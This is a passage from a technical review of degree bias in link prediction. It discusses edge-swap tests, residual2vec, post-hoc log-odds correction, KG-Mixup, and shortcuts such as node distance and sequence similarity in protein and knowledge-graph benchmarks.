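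Edge swaps provide a more direct check. When Chatterjee and colleagues swapped edges in the training and validation data and retrained the model, its test score stayed about the same. They argue that swaps are a weak test here because protein networks contain so many cycles of four nodes that a swap often recreates an existing interaction. That could explain the result if they made few swaps. But a fully randomized network with 706,244 interactions and log-normal degrees (σ = 1) would keep only about 3 percent of its original edges. If they randomized the network fully, the unchanged score would suggest that the model had learned which kinds of protein interact often rather than which ones interact with each other.

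Two further results do not rule out the possibility that the model estimates each protein's degree from its sequence. With random numbers in place of the sequence vectors, the model did no better than guessing, which Chatterjee and colleagues take as evidence against any shortcut. This shows that the model depends on the sequences, but a model that used them to estimate degree would fail in the same way. The model's scores also had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the number of three-edge paths between two proteins, but that number tends to grow with the product of their degrees.

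### Subtracting a null model: residual2vec

The embedding method residual2vec changes the training objective. Kojaku, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Residual2Vec*, start from random walks and subtract what the same walks would produce in a random graph. The target for the dot product of two nodes' vectors is

R(x,y) = ln P(y|x) − ln P₀(y|x).

P(y|x) is the share of positions within ten steps of x that y fills in the real graph, and P₀(y|x) is the same share in the null model. If the null model preserves only degrees, P₀(y|x) is k(y)/2E, where k(y) is the degree of y and E is the number of edges.

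For example, in a graph with 10,000 edges, a node of degree 100 has P₀ = 0.005 and one of degree 4 has P₀ = 0.0002. Suppose walks near x spend 2 percent of their time at the hub and 0.4 percent at the low-degree node. The hub scores ln(0.02/0.005) = 1.4, and the low-degree node scores ln(0.004/0.0002) = 3.0. Although walks visit the hub five times as often, the low-degree node scores higher because its share of visits exceeds its P₀ by a larger factor.

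The subtraction also affects real edges. If a walk reaches nodes in proportion to their degrees after its first step, two joined nodes have

R(x,y) = ln(0.9 + 2E / (10·k(x)·k(y))).

In the same graph, an edge between two nodes of degree 2 gets a value of 6.2, while an edge between two nodes of degree 100 gets 0.1. The degrees alone predict about half an edge between the two hubs, so finding one there adds little. Giving these edges low values would lower the score on an ordinary test, where many hidden edges join hubs.

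To compute the vectors, Kojaku and colleagues set negative values of R to zero and compress the table with singular value decomposition. On six test graphs, at least 99 percent of the entries were zero, which makes the calculation practical for large graphs.

The method had the highest or nearly the highest AUC on all six graphs when the researchers hid half the edges and used uniform negatives. This does not show that embeddings without degree are better at the ordinary test, because the researchers put the degree back for this task. Their score for a pair was

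u(x)·u(y) + ln P₀(x) + ln P₀(y),

and the last two terms add up to ln[k(x)·k(y)/(2E)²], the logarithm of the preferential attachment score divided by a constant. Apart from GloVe, which learns a similar term, the competing methods had no such addition. Kojaku and colleagues report that it improved the results substantially and was a strong predictor by itself. Leaving degree out therefore has a substantial cost on this test.

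The better evidence for the vectors comes from synthetic graphs with 1,000 nodes, very unequal degrees and planted communities. The researchers scored pairs of nodes by the cosine similarity of their vectors, with no degree term, and measured how well the scores separated pairs in the same community from other pairs. Residual2vec had the best or second-best AUC at every level of mixing between communities. DeepWalk, whose objective leaves the full effect of degree in place, did poorly even when only 5 percent of edges ran between communities.

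Kojaku and colleagues also directly measured how well degree predicted the similarity of two vectors, using a graph of citations between journals in different years. Similarities from Laplacian eigenmaps, an older embedding method, depended least on degree. But the method did poorly on the graphs with planted communities, so low dependence on degree is not enough to make an embedding useful.

Residual2vec can also remove patterns other than degree by using a different null model. In the journal graph, the researchers grouped journals by year and used random graphs that preserved the number of citations within and between years. The similarities then depended less on the year of publication. The method needs adjustments for directed graphs, because a walk can reach a node with no outgoing edges.

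### Correcting the scores of a finished model

Degree can also be removed after training, which is useful when retraining is expensive. The correction subtracts the log-odds of the edge prior from the model's log-odds. If the model gives a pair probability p and its edge prior is π, then

corrected score = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[π/(1 − π)].

This is the earlier division of odds in logarithmic form. In that example, the hub gene, with a probability of 0.50 and an edge prior of 0.45, gets a corrected score of 0.20. The obscure gene, with a probability of 0.20 and an edge prior of 0.01, gets 3.2 and now ranks above the hub gene.

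The correction assumes that the model's log-odds contain the full effect of degree. If they contain less, the correction subtracts too much and the corrected score favors low-degree nodes. The next table shows the result for the example with two clues, degree and triangles, each with an AUC of 0.80.

| Weight of degree in the model | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after | Matched test, before | Matched test, after |
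|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

At half weight, the correction does not improve the matched AUC and greatly lowers the ordinary AUC. A model trained on degree-matched negatives belongs in the last row, so adding the correction would make it worse on both tests.

One can estimate the weight by fitting a line to the model's log-odds as a function of the prior's log-odds, and then subtract only the fitted amount. But the number of common neighbors also tends to rise with degree, so the subtraction may remove some of the evidence they provide.

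Very small priors also make the corrected score sensitive to small errors in the model's probability. A pair with a model probability of 0.01 and an edge prior of 0.0001 gets a corrected score of 4.6, well above both genes in the example, even though the model considers the link unlikely. If the correct probability were 0.001, the score would be 2.3. Small errors can therefore fill the top of the corrected list with rare pairs. Requiring a minimum model probability before ranking would limit this. A prior estimated as zero makes the score infinite, so the prior needs to be estimated by pooling pairs with the same degrees.

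### Adding synthetic triples: KG-Mixup

Shomer and colleagues' KG-Mixup adds training data for tail entities that rarely occur with a given relation. It addresses the gap in accuracy between low-degree and high-degree entities, which is a different problem from a model's reliance on degree.

Their example is the triple (Europe, Has Country, Germany). Germany occurs only once as the tail of this relation, so the method looks for other triples that end in Germany, such as (Belgium, Borders, Germany). It then blends the vectors:

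- head = λ·Europe + (1 − λ)·Belgium
- relation = λ·Has Country + (1 − λ)·Borders
- tail = Germany

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The blended head and relation let the model apply what it has learned about Germany's location to the rarer fact, even though they do not correspond to anything in the graph. In most experiments, five blended triples were added for each triple below the degree threshold. A threshold of 5 worked best on the CoDEx-M benchmark, and 15, the highest value tried, worked worst.

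The table shows mean reciprocal rank before and after adding KG-Mixup.

| Benchmark | Model | All triples | Tail-relation degree 1–9 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.330 → 0.343 | 0.124 → 0.139 | 0.710 → 0.707 |
| FB15k-237 | TuckER | 0.352 → 0.358 | 0.147 → 0.156 | 0.714 → 0.709 |
| NELL-995 | ConvE | 0.509 → 0.511 | 0.572 → 0.596 | 0.919 → 0.906 |
| NELL-995 | TuckER | 0.521 → 0.522 | 0.582 → 0.607 | 0.906 → 0.923 |
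| CoDEx-M | ConvE | 0.317 → 0.317 | 0.080 → 0.090 | 0.653 → 0.644 |
| CoDEx-M | TuckER | 0.317 → 0.319 | 0.083 → 0.087 | 0.639 → 0.653 |

Scores on rare tails improve in all six cases, and the ordinary score does not fall. But most of the gap between common and rare tails remains. For ConvE on FB15k-237, it shrinks only from 0.586 to 0.568.

Some of KG-Mixup's overall gain comes from averaging the model's weights from several points in training. For ConvE on FB15k-237, this averaging and the synthetic triples each raised the overall score from 0.330 to 0.337 when used alone, but only the synthetic triples helped with rare tails. Repeating the rare triples more often, a common remedy for unbalanced data, lowered the overall score to 0.305.

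These results do not show that the models stopped using frequency. A model could rank Germany higher for a few queries and still answer "US dollar" for every film's budget, and its score on common tails would stay as high as before. One could test this by ranking each right answer only against tails with a similar tail-relation degree, or by retraining the model after swapping edges within each relation. The evaluation of KG-Mixup used the ordinary filtered ranking.

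Node duplication, which Guo and colleagues developed for ordinary graphs, has a similar aim. It copies low-degree nodes and connects each to its copy before training. Compared with graph neural networks and earlier methods for low-degree nodes, it improved results by an average of 38 percent for nodes without edges, 13 percent for low-degree nodes and 7 percent for the rest. As with KG-Mixup, better accuracy on low-degree nodes is not evidence that a model's scores have become independent of degree.

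### Tuning to the corrected test

Researchers who choose models by their score on a corrected test may select ones that exploit the test's remaining flaws. In the dark-web graph, for example, degree-proportional negatives left a clear degree signal. A model trained on negatives from the same sampler can learn this signal, and tuning on such a test would favor that model. A final test that matches the target for each source would expose part of the problem.

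The test also determines which settings look best. Someone tuning the combined scores of Zhang and Zhao on the matched test would leave centrality out, even if they intended to search all unconnected pairs, where centrality might help.

How developers test a model can also improve it. CCSynergy, which predicts drug synergy, lost less performance than other models in the entity-balanced test. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this partly to its developers' use of stratified tests, which had already discouraged reliance on degree ratios.

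The retraining test on swapped graphs does not depend on matched negatives. If the training method prevents a model from using degree, the AUC on a swapped graph with uniform negatives should be close to 0.5. If the AUC is close to that of the degree product, the method has not worked. The same model must also score well on the real graph with matched negatives, because a model that guesses at random would pass the swapped-graph test.

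### Distance, similarity and other shortcuts

Removing degree as a signal can make a model rely more on other differences between positive and negative training pairs. In a graph with many triangles, the two nodes in a degree-matched negative pair are still farther apart than the two nodes of a hidden edge. A graph neural network can learn to detect this difference in distance without learning which kinds of shared neighbor matter.

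Negatives from distant pairs make the shortcut stronger. In a graph of proteins and ligands, the two ends of a hidden edge are often three steps apart, while AI-Bind's training negatives are seven steps apart and many of its test negatives are at least 11. Any model that could measure distance would easily separate the hidden edges from the negatives. AI-Bind takes only chemical structures and sequences as input, but the same negatives would be poor training data for a graph neural network.

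Sequence similarity gives protein models another shortcut. If a test protein is nearly identical to one in the training data, a model can copy the training protein's partners. Entity balancing prevents a model from gaining by copying the training protein's degree ratio, but the model can still gain by copying its partners. Assigning proteins to the training and test sets at random, as Chatterjee and colleagues did for UPNA-PPI, can leave close relatives in both sets. In the earlier experiments of Bernett and colleagues, every model did no better than random guessing once the researchers kept similar sequences on the same side of the split.

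Copying a protein's predicted partners from a close relative often works, since similar proteins tend to bind to similar partners. It fails for proteins from unfamiliar families, about which biologists have the least other evidence. Ahmadian and colleagues warn that interaction data may contain other shortcuts, such as traces of how curators selected and labeled the examples, and that each would need its own correction.
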